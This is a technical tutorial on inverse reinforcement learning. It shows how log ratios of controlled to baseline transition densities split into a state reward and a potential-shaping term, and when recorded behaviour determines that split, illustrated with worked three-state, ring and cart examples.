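# Separating reward from value-function shaping terms in log transition-density ratios

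## What the log ratio of transition densities contains

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its recorded behaviour. For example, an observer might watch a driver change lanes or a program play a board game, and try to work out which situations that behaviour is meant to reach. In reinforcement learning, somebody supplies the goal and an algorithm looks for behaviour that achieves it.

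In both problems, a *state* x describes the situation at one time step, and a *transition* takes the system from x to the next state y. A *reward* is a number that scores each step. The agent tries to make its total reward large, but each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. The *value function* V(x) is the total discounted reward the agent expects to collect from state x onwards.

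Reward and value are easy to confuse in behavioural data. Someone who hurries down a corridor every morning might like the corridor, but more likely they want the coffee at the end of it. The corridor then has a high value but no reward of its own, and it loses that value if the coffee machine moves. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules stops working. They argue that to predict an agent in a changed environment, an observer needs the specific reward the agent faces, not just any reward that matches its past behaviour. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that an engineer can reuse a learned reward under different dynamics, while a learned value function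 may need dynamics close to the ones that produced it.

One way to get at the reward is to compare the agent's transitions with those of the same system when nobody is steering it. Write b(y|x) for the *baseline* probability of moving from x to y, and π(y|x) for the *controlled* probability, the one that holds while the agent pursues its goal. (In continuous spaces these are densities.) The log ratio is

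L(x,y) = (1/β) ln [π(y|x) / b(y|x)]

where the scale β, a positive number, says how strongly differences in value change behaviour. L is positive for transitions that the agent makes more often than the baseline does, and negative for those it avoids. Under one particular model of the agent, L has a simple and exact composition.

### The linearly solvable model

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, the agent picks from a menu of actions and each action fixes the probabilities of the next state. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, proposed a model in which the agent picks those probabilities directly. It may follow the baseline for free. Any departure costs something, and the price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

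KL(π‖b) at x = Σ_y π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / b(y|x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Todorov wrote the model in terms of costs and mostly without discounting. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, uses the discounted version with rewards, in which the reward for a step from x is

r(x) = q(x) − (1/β) KL(π‖b)

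Here q(x), the state reward, is the part that depends only on where the agent is. A large β makes control cheap.

Todorov's smallest example is a coin toss. The baseline is a fair coin, heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the controller may bias the coin but incurs a KL penalty for doing so (with β = 1). Ruling out heads would bring the total cost to ln 2, about 0.69. The best policy leaves heads with probability 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38. Agents in this model generally favour low-cost outcomes but keep some randomness, because removing the last of it would add more to the KL penalty than it would save in outcome cost.

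In this model, the agent also cannot move from x to y if the baseline never does, because the KL divergence would then be infinite. Todorov counts this as a benefit because it stops the agent from jumping straight to its goal or making physically impossible transitions.

(The name "linearly solvable" comes from the undiscounted case, where the exponential of the value function solves a linear equation. As Uchibe notes, discounting makes that equation nonlinear. The name has stuck anyway.)

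### From the model to the identity

Todorov (2014), in *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, a set of lecture slides, derives the optimal behaviour in a few lines for the undiscounted case, and the same steps work with a discount factor. They start from the Bellman equation, which equates the value of a state with the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, under the best available choice:

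V(x) = q(x) + max over π of Σ_y π(y|x) [ γV(y) − (1/β) ln (π(y|x)/b(y|x)) ]

Now rewrite γV(y) as (1/β) ln exp(βγV(y)) and merge the two logarithms. The sum becomes

−(1/β) Σ_y π(y|x) ln [ π(y|x) / (b(y|x) exp(βγV(y))) ]

This is almost a KL divergence between π and the weights b(y|x) exp(βγV(y)). The only defect is that the weights do not add up to 1. So let G(x) be their total, G(x) = Σ_y b(y|x) exp(βγV(y)), and let m(y|x) = b(y|x) exp(βγV(y)) / G(x), which is a proper distribution. The sum is then equal to

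(1/β) ln G(x) − (1/β) KL(π‖m)

The agent controls only the second term, and the best it can do there is zero, which it achieves by setting π equal to m. That settles both the optimal transitions and the value function:

π(y|x) = b(y|x) exp(βγV(y)) / G(x)

V(x) = q(x) + (1/β) ln G(x)

The optimal agent takes the baseline and tilts it towards valuable next states. Divide the first equation by b(y|x), take logarithms and divide by β, which gives L(x,y) = γV(y) − (1/β) ln G(x). The second equation says that (1/β) ln G(x) is V(x) − q(x). Substituting,

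L(x,y) = q(x) + γV(y) − V(x)

In this identity, only γV(y) depends on the destination, so an agent's preferences among possible next states give information about value but none about reward. The reward q(x) shifts all the log ratios out of x by the same amount and appears only in combination with V(x), which suggests why the two are hard to separate.

Uchibe warns that the right-hand side is not a temporal-difference error, although it resembles r + γV(y) − V(x), the quantity that many reinforcement-learning algorithms drive towards zero on average. The right-hand side includes only q(x), the state-dependent part of the reward, while the full reward also subtracts the control cost. With the full reward, the temporal-difference error is L(x,y) − (1/β) KL(π‖b), which averages to zero over the agent's own transitions. L therefore averages to (1/β) KL(π‖b), which is positive wherever the agent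 departs from the baseline. Fitting q and V by pushing the right-hand side to an average of zero in every state would fit an agent that never departs from the baseline.

### Three states on a line

To illustrate the parts with a made-up example, suppose states 1, 2 and 3 lie on a line from left to right. Under the baseline, the system stays put or moves to a neighbouring state, with each option equally likely. Let γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and let the value function be V = (0, 1, 2), so the agent does better further right.

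The Bellman equation gives the state rewards. For state 1, G(1) is the average of exp(0) and exp(0.9), which is 1.730, so q(1) = 0 − ln 1.730 = −0.548. The same calculation gives q(2) = −0.154 and q(3) = 0.552. The optimal rule gives the controlled probabilities, from which we calculate the log ratios.

| From | To | Baseline | Controlled | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 | −0.548 |
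| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.711 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.105 | −1.154 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.259 | −0.254 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.636 | 0.646 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.289 | −0.548 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.711 | 0.352 |

The ratios out of state 1 are the same two numbers as the ratios out of state 3, though the reward is −0.548 in state 1 and 0.552 in state 3, so reading rewards directly off the ratios would be wrong here.

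An observer who has only the last column, plus γ and β, can run the calculation backwards. Subtract two ratios that start from the same state, and q(x) and V(x) cancel. From state 1, L(1,2) − L(1,1) = 0.900. That difference must be γ[V(2) − V(1)], so V(2) exceeds V(1) by 1. From state 2, L(2,3) − L(2,2) is also 0.900, so V(3) exceeds V(2) by 1. Set V(1) to 0 and the value function is (0, 1, 2) again. Rearranging the identity as q(x) = L(x,y) − γV(y) + V(x) then gives the rewards:

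- q(1) = L(1,1) − 0 + 0 = −0.548
- q(2) = L(2,2) − 0.9 + 1 = −0.154
- q(3) = L(3,3) − 1.8 + 2 = 0.552

Setting V(1) to 0 was arbitrary, because adding a constant c to every value and (1 − γ)c, here 0.1c, to every state reward changes none of the seven ratios. The recovery also did not use all the differences in the table. L(2,2) − L(2,1) and L(3,3) − L(3,2) measure the same two value gaps from other starting states, and both equal 0.900. If either had been different, no state reward would have fitted the data.

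*Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) develops algorithms for inferring costs and values in this model. It makes the strong claim that a continuum of reward and value functions explains the same behaviour in generic decision processes, but that this ambiguity disappears in linearly solvable ones. In the example this is right, apart from the constant. The result depends on how the baseline connects the states (they are linked here, but not in every system), and much more on the assumption that the reward depends only on the current state.

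### Every value function gives a reward that fits

Drop that assumption and let the reward be some function R(x,y) of both the current and the next state, with the same control cost as before. Pick any function W of the state whatsoever, and define

R(x,y) = L(x,y) − γW(y) + W(x)

An agent with this reward behaves exactly as the observed one does, and W is its value function. To check, repeat the derivation with R(x,y) in place of q(x). The agent's value function U now has to satisfy

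exp(βU(x)) = Σ_y b(y|x) exp(β[R(x,y) + γU(y)])

If U = W, the terms in W(y) cancel. Since b(y|x) exp(βL(x,y)) equals π(y|x), the right-hand side is exp(βW(x)) times the sum of π(y|x) over y, and that sum is 1. So U = W satisfies the equation, and the optimal transitions are π.

With finitely many states, there is no second solution either. Let g = U − W. The equation reduces to exp(βg(x)) = Σ_y π(y|x) exp(βγg(y)), and the right-hand side is a weighted average. Where g is smallest, this gives min g ≥ γ min g, so g cannot be negative anywhere. Where g is largest, it gives max g ≤ γ max g, so g cannot be positive. Cao and colleagues use a similar argument to prove the corresponding theorem for agents that choose actions: for a fixed policy and discount factor, every choice of value function corresponds to exactly one reward.

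In the three-state example, setting W to (2, 1, 0), the true values in reverse, changes the reward for moving from 1 to 2 to 0.352 − 0.9 + 2 = 1.452 and the reward for moving from 2 to 3 to 1.646. The reward for staying in 3 remains 0.352. An agent with these rewards and values is rewarded for moving right, but its expected future reward falls the further right it gets. Its transition probabilities are identical to those in the table, so no amount of data from this environment could distinguish it from an agent that prefers state 3.

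The seven ratios contain only four independent numbers, because the controlled probabilities out of each of the three states must sum to 1. Four numbers can't fully determine seven transition rewards, so three unknowns remain, one for each value of W. Cao and colleagues do the same count for the general case and find one free number per state.

If W is zero everywhere, the reward equals L. The agent then has nothing to gain from the future, because the control cost exactly cancels the expected reward in every state. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse methods tacitly assume such a myopic agent by treating the log probability of a choice as its reward.

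### Potential shaping

All these rewards belong to one family, which was known in reinforcement learning well before anyone applied it to log ratios. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) summarizes the original result, by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). *Potential shaping* adds γΦ(y) − Φ(x) to the reward for each transition from x to y, where Φ can be any function of the state and is called a *potential*. Along a path, each intermediate state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounting makes the two cancel. After T steps, the shaping has added γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state) to the discounted total. If Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(first state), is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which one is best.

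Individual steps may still give a shaping bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common statement that a cycle generates no shaping reward. With Φ = V in the three-state example, moving from 1 to 2 adds 0.9 to the reward and moving back subtracts 1. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 and the agent gains nothing from the full cycle.

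In the identity L(x,y) = q(x) + γV(y) − V(x), the log ratio is the state reward q(x) plus a potential-based shaping term, γV(y) − V(x), whose potential is the agent's own value function V. Splitting the ratio means subtracting this term to recover q(x).

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a term added to the reward must be potential shaping if it preserves optimal policies under all possible transition dynamics. Jenner and colleagues show that this remains true when the term only has to preserve optimal policies under a much smaller set of dynamics, provided some of those dynamics let the agent control which of the possible next states it reaches.

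Within the original environment, then, shaping does not affect comparisons between policies. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the log of the observed policy, a heavily shaped reward, to measure how much better one policy is than another. This works because every compatible reward gives the same difference. The paper restricts the result to comparisons under a common discount factor and common transition probabilities. If these differ, compatible rewards generally give different answers.

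### What goes wrong in a new environment

Potential shaping is harmless under any dynamics as long as the shaping term is computed from each pair of consecutive states the agent actually visits. It can cause problems when the shaped reward is stored in another form.

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes the usual way a learned reward comes to depend on the dynamics it was trained under. Suppose the dynamics are deterministic and the learned reward is a function of state and action. The shaping term then contains the potential of the state that the action led to during training. If the dynamics change so that the action leads to a different state, the learned reward still includes the potential of the old one.

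The three-state example shows how badly stored log ratios can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose the agent has buttons for left, stay and right that work with certainty, and there is no control cost. The log ratios are stored as rewards for pressing buttons, so pressing right in state 2 gives 0.646. With the original wiring, the best plan from state 2 under both the stored reward and the true state reward q is to go right and stay in state 3. If the left and right buttons are then swapped in state 2 only, pressing right there still gives 0.646 but leads to state 1, where pressing right gives 0.352 and leads back to state 2. Under the stored reward, the discounted total is 5.07 for shuttling between these two states forever and 2.01 for going to state 3 and staying there. Under q, shuttling is worth −3.4 and staying in state 3 is worth 4.8. An agent with the stored reward would therefore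 shuttle, while an agent with q would learn the new buttons and go to state 3.

Fu and colleagues call a reward of this sort *entangled* with the dynamics. Their example is the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's optimal behaviour from that state. In their setting, the advantage equals the log of the optimal policy. It is the action-based counterpart of L.

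Even if an observer keeps L as a function of state pairs, L(x,y) is undefined where the baseline never moves from x to y, because the agent never does either and the ratio is zero over zero. The data therefore don't constrain the reward on those transitions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows more generally that rewards depending on the next state can take any value on impossible transitions without changing behaviour. A new environment may well make some of those transitions possible.

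Suppose a passage opens from state 1 to state 3, so that the baseline out of state 1 becomes one third for each of the three states, and nothing else changes. The table has no entry for this transition. If the missing entry is set to zero and the table is used as the reward, the agent takes the passage with probability 0.333, the same as the new baseline, and prefers the old route through state 2, which it takes with probability 0.474. With the true state reward, the agent takes the passage with probability 0.573. The entry that would have produced this behaviour is q(1) + γV(3) − V(1) = 1.252, but an observer who can compute it has already separated the reward from the value terms in the ratio, and could have carried over q alone.

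## Checking whether the data determine the split

In the three-state example, an observer who knew that the reward depends only on the current state could recover everything except a constant. In other environments, the same assumption leaves several numbers undetermined. The observer can count them from a list of the transitions the baseline allows, before recording any behaviour.

### When two solutions fit equally well

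Suppose the pairs (q, V) and (q′, V′) both reproduce the log ratios. Let d = V′ − V and e = q′ − q. Subtracting one identity from the other gives

0 = e(x) + γd(y) − d(x)

for every y in the *successor set* of x, meaning the states that the baseline can reach from x in one step. So γd(y) = d(x) − e(x). The right-hand side does not involve y, so (unless γ is zero) d has the same value at every successor of x.

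The converse also holds. If a function d is constant on every successor set, with value D(x) on the successors of x, then the value function V + d and the reward q(x) + d(x) − γD(x) together reproduce every log ratio. Two solutions therefore fit equally well exactly when the difference between their value functions is constant on every successor set.

This is potential shaping again, with Φ = −d. A shaping term γΦ(y) − Φ(x) normally depends on the destination y, so the state-only assumption excludes it. But if Φ has the same value at every successor of x, the term depends only on x, and the assumption allows it as a state reward.

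The Bellman equation links reward to value, but it can't rule out the alternatives, because every pair (q′, V′) that reproduces L satisfies it automatically. This follows from the earlier result that every value function W has a reward that fits. For W = V′, that reward is L(x,y) − γV′(y) + V′(x), which equals q′(x), so V′ is the value function of an agent with reward q′. More generally, for any V there is a q that satisfies the equation. A small Bellman error in a fitted model shows that its reward and value function are consistent with each other, but it is no reason to prefer them to another pair.

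### Counting the free numbers

The condition on d turns into a short procedure:

1. List the successor set of each state.
2. Put all the members of each successor set into one class.
3. Merge any classes that have a state in common, and repeat until none do.
4. Give each state that appears in no successor set a class of its own, then count the classes.

States in the same class are *linked*. The difference d must be constant within each class but can differ freely between classes, so k classes leave k free constants. Raising V by c throughout one class adds c to the reward of every state in that class and subtracts γc from the reward of every state whose successors are in it. If there is only one class, both changes apply to every state, so every reward rises by the harmless constant (1 − γ)c.

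The recovery worked for the three states on a line because their successor sets, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3}, merge into one class.

A state that is never a successor might be a starting position that the system never returns to. No earlier choice depends on its value, so its reward and value can rise together without changing what the agent does. Cao and colleagues make the same point about states that an agent leaves immediately and never revisits.

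The check is simpler when the baseline can undo every move in one step, as in many physical layouts. Two states are then linked if a path with an even number of steps joins them, so a connected environment has one class if it contains a loop with an odd number of steps and two classes otherwise. Staying put counts as a loop of one step. On a chessboard where each step goes up, down, left or right, every loop has an even number of steps, so the dark squares form one class and the light squares another. If a piece that bumps into the edge stays where it is, the two classes merge.

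Including a clock in the state makes the problem worse. Suppose the state includes the day of the week and each step lasts a day. All successors of a Thursday state are Friday states, so the environment has at least seven classes. Because Friday arrives whatever a person does, their behaviour can't show whether they like Fridays, though it may show how they like to spend them.

When some moves are one-way, a system can have no fixed period and still have several classes. Cao and colleagues use a three-state example in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. It has loops of two and three steps, so it has no fixed period. Its successor sets are {B, C}, {A} and {B}, so B and C are linked, but A is linked to neither. Adding 1 to the reward in A and subtracting γ from the reward in B doesn't change behaviour, because the agent can only enter A from B.

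Cao and colleagues introduced that example to show that behaviour in it *does* determine the reward up to a constant when the agent has a fixed number of steps left, a reward that stays the same over time, and a known payoff at the end. Such an agent behaves differently as the deadline approaches, so each remaining time gives a new set of equations, whereas an agent with no deadline behaves the same way forever and gives only one set. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies deadlines in deterministic environments. It uses the idea of a *coverable* graph, in which a single number of steps is enough to reach any state-action pair from some starting point. The paper's conditions and the class count test different properties, so passing one does not imply passing the other.

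The class count uses no behavioural data and relies on the state-only assumption, which the data can sometimes check. A state with m successors supplies m − 1 differences in value, while n states in k classes have only n − k differences to recover. Any surplus differences, such as the two on the three-state line, are checks. If they disagree by more than sampling error, no state-only reward fits. For agents that choose actions, Cao and colleagues prove the equivalent result that a state-only reward exists exactly when a set of linear equations in the value function has a solution.

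### A ring where the split fails

A made-up ring of four states, numbered 0 to 3, illustrates the effect of a second class. The baseline steps left or right with equal probability, γ is 0.9 and β is 1. Every step moves between an even state and an odd one, so the successor sets are {1, 3} and {0, 2}. These sets have no state in common, so there are two classes.

Let the true reward be zero everywhere. The agent then has no reason to depart from the baseline, and every log ratio is zero. Now add 1 to the reward of the even states and −0.9 to the reward of the odd ones. With a value of 1 in even states and 0 in odd states, the identity gives

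- from even to odd: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0
- from odd to even: −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0

The log ratios and the behaviour haven't changed. Every path from an even state now earns exactly 1 more in total than before, and every path from an odd state earns the same total as before, so the change gives the agent no reason to go left instead of right. Kim and colleagues call such rewards *trajectory equivalent*, meaning that they imply the same preferences among paths from a given start, even though they differ at individual states.

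The consistency checks don't distinguish the altered reward from the true one here. This ring gives four value differences but only two are needed, so the other two serve as checks, and both rewards pass them.

Under some changes to the environment, both rewards still predict the same behaviour. This happens if the baseline starts stepping left 90% of the time, because even and odd states still alternate. The predictions differ if the baseline can also stay put, with staying, going left and going right each having a probability of 1/3. Under the true reward of zero, the agent stays 33% of the time. Under the altered reward, the Bellman equation gives even states a value about 1.50 higher than odd states. The factor exp(0.9 × 1.50) is about 3.87, so the predicted probability of staying is 3.87/(3.87 + 2), or 66%, in an even state and 1/(1 + 2 × 3.87), or 11%, in an odd one.

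An observer who had picked the altered reward would expect the agent to linger on even states, and would be wrong by a factor of two in one direction and three in the other. The original recordings could not have revealed this error, but counting the classes would have shown the risk. The ring with staying has a single class, so behaviour recorded there would have ruled out the altered reward.

### Are cost and value "uniquely defined"?

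The ring is a linearly solvable problem, so it is a counterexample to Dvijotham and Todorov's claim that cost and value in such problems are "uniquely defined given the policy". Given the baseline, γ, β and a state-only reward, the policy determines the value function only up to one number per class, and the value function then determines the reward.

The ambiguity affects their estimation method, which looks for the value function that makes the observed transitions most likely. As they point out, the likelihood depends only on how often the agent enters and leaves each state. On the ring, raising the value of the even states changes one part of the log likelihood in proportion to the number of entries into even states, and another part, with the opposite sign, in proportion to the number of departures from odd states. Every entry into an even state is a departure from an odd one, so the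 two changes cancel. The likelihood is convex in the value function, as they say, so there are no false optima. But it is completely flat in one direction for each class, and where an optimiser stops along that direction depends on its starting point and on any regularisation.

In the paper's grid-world experiment, the data determine the split up to the usual constant. The grid allows diagonal moves, so three neighbouring squares can form a three-step loop. A connected grid with such a loop has one class. If the agent could move only horizontally and vertically and could not stay put, the grid would have two classes.

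Mechanical systems are a more serious exception. For continuous problems, Dvijotham and Todorov divide time into steps of length h and require random disturbances to act on the same parts of the state as the controls. For a cart on a track, the state is a position p and a velocity v, and both the motor and the disturbances act on the velocity. The next velocity can take any value, but the next position must be p + hv. All the successors of a state therefore share one position, so each position is a separate class. For any function d of position, adding d(p) − γd(p + hv) to the reward leaves the cart's behaviour unchanged.

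The data therefore allow infinitely many splits in a textbook control problem. The stronger assumption that the reward depends only on position rules out this freedom, because the added term must then be the same at every velocity, which forces d to be constant. An observer who lets the reward depend on velocity as well would need some other reason to choose among the candidates.

### The decomposability condition

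Fu and colleagues also arrived at the linked-state test while developing an adversarial method, which trains a classifier to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's. They wanted to know when the learned reward would still work if the dynamics changed. They call a learned reward *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it produces the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them.

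Their *decomposability condition* requires every state to be linked to every other, so that all states form one class. Two states are linked if some state can reach both in one step, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. They note that adding a self-transition to every state of an ergodic environment (roughly, one where the system keeps returning to every state) is enough to satisfy the condition. In the ring, the option to stay put provided these self-transitions.

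The condition is useful because it lets us separate a sum of two functions into its terms, up to a constant. Suppose a(x) + b(y) = c(x) + d(y) for every possible transition from x to y, where a, b, c and d are arbitrary functions. Then a(x) − c(x) = d(y) − b(y). The left side is the same for all successors of x, so the right side must be too. Links extend this equality across successor sets to every state, so both sides are constant.

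Theorem 5.1 in their paper is the sufficiency result. Suppose the true reward is a function of state, the training environment satisfies the decomposability condition, and an algorithm finds some state-only reward that produces the optimal policy there. Then the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The proof uses the Q-function, Q(x, a), which is the value of taking action a in state x and behaving optimally afterwards. Two rewards produce the same policy exactly when their Q-functions differ by some function f(x), since the policy depends only on comparisons between actions in the same state. Putting this difference into the Bellman equation gives

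q′(x) = q(x) + γE[f(y) | x, a] − f(x)

for every action a, where E is the average over next states. Neither reward depends on the action, so the average of f over next states must be the same whichever action the agent takes. Fu and colleagues conclude that f is equal at all successors of x. The links then make f constant, and the learned reward differs from the true one by a constant.

Equal averages imply equal values if each action has only one possible next state, because the average is then a single value. The implication doesn't hold in general. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The agent can't reach that state more often, so it chooses its actions uniformly, just as it would if all the rewards were equal. The environment satisfies the decomposability condition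 because every state is linked to every other, but the agent's behaviour contains no information about the reward.

Cao and colleagues repair the theorem by requiring either that transitions are deterministic or that each state has at least as many actions as possible next states, with linearly independent distributions over those next states. Under that requirement, the linked-state test is both necessary and sufficient. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the general condition without using links. It says that a state-only reward is identified only if no non-constant potential Φ makes Φ(x) − γE[Φ(y) | x, a] independent of the action. In the linearly solvable model, the linked-state test is always necessary and sufficient because the agent sets the probability of each successor directly.

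By Theorem 5.2, the necessity result, a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be a function of state alone. Fu and colleagues argue this with an example. From a start state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and both states lead back to S. The true reward is 1 in A and −1 in B. Moving these rewards one step earlier, onto the actions, produces the same behaviour. But if the two actions' destinations are then swapped, an agent with the action-based reward keeps choosing a and so ends up in B.

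Taken literally, Theorem 5.2 is too strong, because potential shaping computed from the states the agent actually visits depends on the next state but is harmless under any dynamics. The conclusion is right for rewards that depend on the state and the action, and there is a shorter proof than the paper's. If all the actions in a state have identical consequences, an agent with a state-only reward has no preference among them, while an agent whose reward differs between actions does, so their policies differ.

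Later work has relied on Theorem 5.1, sometimes without its condition. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that learns a reward by matching how often an expert visits each state. It cites the theorem to claim that the method recovers a state-only reward up to a constant, and the only requirement it states alongside this claim is that the true reward be a function of state. Anyone using such a guarantee should first count the classes.

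### The rank condition

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the decomposability condition with a condition on the rank of a matrix. For n states, let P be the matrix of controlled transitions, with π(y|x) in row x and column y. The condition is that P − I has rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix.

They begin with the same equation as Fu and colleagues, e(x) = γE[f(y) | x, a] − f(x) for every action a, where e is the difference between the learned and true rewards. They average this over the agent's choice of actions, which gives e = (γP − I)f in matrix form. Then they consider the solutions of (γP − I)f = 0 as γ approaches 1. If P − I has rank n − 1, those solutions approach constants, so they conclude that f is constant and the reward is correct up to a constant.

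This derivation has two problems. Averaging over actions merges several equations per state into one, but the separate equations are what constrained f. More seriously, setting the right-hand side to zero assumes e = 0, meaning the two rewards are already equal. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, so every f gives some e and the averaged equation excludes no f.

The rank of P − I equals n − 1 exactly when the agent ends up circulating in the same group of states wherever it starts. On the ring, the agent keeps visiting all four states, so the rank is 3. But the ring has two classes, and the altered reward above shows that the data do not determine the split there, even though the rank condition holds.

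The two tests can also disagree the other way round. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the middle state leads to each of the three with probability 1/3, and the two outer states are traps that the agent never leaves. All three states are linked, but the rank is 1 instead of the required 2, and they conclude that the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues cannot extract a transferable reward from this environment. If the agent controls where it goes from the middle state, however, its behaviour does determine the reward. Its choice there shows how much more it values one trap than the other. An agent in a trap collects the same reward forever, so the trap's value is its reward divided by 1 − γ, and the difference in value gives the difference in reward. (Their non-constant f does solve the equation at γ = 1, but it does so with e = 0, so it doesn't produce a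 second reward.)

| Environment | Linked classes | Rank of P − I | Rank required | Reward determined up to a constant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, left or right | 2 | 3 | 3 | No |
| Ring, left, right or stay | 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| A to B or C, B to A, C to B | 2 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Middle state and two traps | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

The last column assumes a state-only reward, a known γ below 1, and an agent that controls its next state. Under those assumptions, the class count is right in all four rows and the rank condition is right in one.

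Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the rank condition is likely to hold in a large environment with an unobserved transition matrix. They treat the matrix as random and draw each row from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which is equivalent to drawing n independent exponential random numbers and dividing each by their sum. They prove that P − I has one singular value equal to zero and that, with high probability, all the others are within order n^(−1/4) of 1. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches different directions, and the number of non-zero ones is the rank. The rank is therefore almost certainly n − 1, and the non-zero singular values are far from zero. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this result. They infer that when adversarial methods fail to transfer a reward,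 the cause is the reinforcement-learning algorithm used for training, not the framework.

The mathematics may be fine, but the random model leaves out the local transitions that cause the trouble. A row drawn from a flat Dirichlet distribution has no zeros, so every state can reach every other in one step and all states form one class. Transitions in real environments are mostly local, and a square on a 900-square grid has perhaps four or five successors. In a ring of 900 states with equal probabilities of stepping left and right, the smallest non-zero singular value of P − I is about 0.00002, which is far from 1. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to obstacles by setting some entries to zero in a limited number of rows, and in their maze simulations the singular values move further from 1 as the barriers get wider. An environment whose transition matrix is almost entirely zeros falls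 well outside that extension.

### Classes that are barely linked

Both tests give yes-or-no answers, which errors in the transition data can flip. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns, about a different rank condition for combining several experts, that rank is very sensitive to small perturbations and that checking it on estimated matrices may mislead. The class count is also sensitive to errors. If a faulty sensor records one jump from an even state to an even state on the ring, the count drops from two classes to one, and the observer wrongly concludes that the data determine the reward. If a possible transition is too rare to appear in the recordings, a single class can look like two. Knowledge of which moves are physically possible is a better basis for the count than a raw log, if it is available.

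Even when a link joins two classes, it may appear too rarely in the data to determine the reward precisely. Suppose the baseline on the ring stays in place with probability 0.001, and the true reward is again zero. There is now one class, so with unlimited data the reward is unique up to a constant. But 10,000 recorded steps would contain only about ten stays, and the logarithm of a probability estimated from ten events has a standard error of about 0.32. Dividing by γ gives an uncertainty of about 0.35 in the gap in value between even and odd states, even if the observer knows the baseline exactly. If the value of odd states is held fixed, this produces an error of about 0.35 in the reward of every even state and about 0.32, with the opposite sign, in the reward of every odd state. Halving these errors would take four times as much data.

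For problems of this sort, Cao and colleagues suggest using the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest singular value of the linear system that the observer has to solve. (The smallest is always zero, because of the constant.) A large ratio means that small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the reward. For the log ratio, the system has one row for each pair of states with a common predecessor. Weighting each row by how precisely the data determine the difference in log ratio between the two states makes rare links count for less.

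## Collecting baseline data and estimating the ratio

The examples so far began with exact log ratios. In practice, an observer has to estimate the ratio from two lists of recorded transitions, one from the agent and one from the baseline. The baseline list needs more thought, because it is rarely obvious what a system does when no agent is controlling it.

### What can serve as a baseline

The identity holds for any baseline, as long as the agent is penalized by the KL divergence for departing from it. Uchibe usually builds the baseline from a random policy, which chooses actions uniformly. For the board game Reversi, the baseline transitions came from games between two random players. An engineer with a physical model of the uncontrolled system can calculate b and needs to estimate only π. The baseline can also come from other behaviour. *確率推論による順・逆強化学習*, Uchibe's slides on forward and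 inverse reinforcement learning, compares a rat's behaviour before and after it learned which lever to press for a tone. In a robot navigation task in the same slides, the experimenters supplied the baseline policy.

These choices give q different meanings. Replacing b with another baseline b′ adds (1/β) ln [b(y|x)/b′(y|x)] to every log ratio, so the fitted reward and value function have to change to account for the added term.

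Suppose the baseline is another agent, and both agents solve linearly solvable problems with the same passive dynamics, γ and β. Give the observed agent the subscript 1 and the other agent the subscript 2. Each has its own log ratio against the passive dynamics, and subtracting one from the other gives

(1/β) ln [π₁(y|x) / π₂(y|x)] = [q₁(x) − q₂(x)] + γ[V₁(y) − V₂(y)] − [V₁(x) − V₂(x)]

So the recovered reward is the difference between the two agents' rewards. Under these assumptions, the rat's recovered reward would be the reward that training added. If the rat liked a warm corner equally before and after training, the recovered reward would not include that preference.

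*Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, a patent on work by Uchibe and Kenji Doya, covers the case where the observer has neither a model nor baseline data. It sets b(y|x) to 1 everywhere and argues that this loses no generality, since constant shifts in the reward and value function can compensate. Such shifts can compensate for choosing 1 over another constant, but not for passive dynamics that differ from state to state. In the three-state example, giving every possible move a weight of 1 changes the state rewards to −1.241, −1.252 and −0.141. State 2's reward was 0.394 higher than state 1's and is now slightly lower. A uniform density turns the KL penalty into a bonus for randomness, and state 2 offers three moves instead of two, so a smaller reward there explains the same behaviour.

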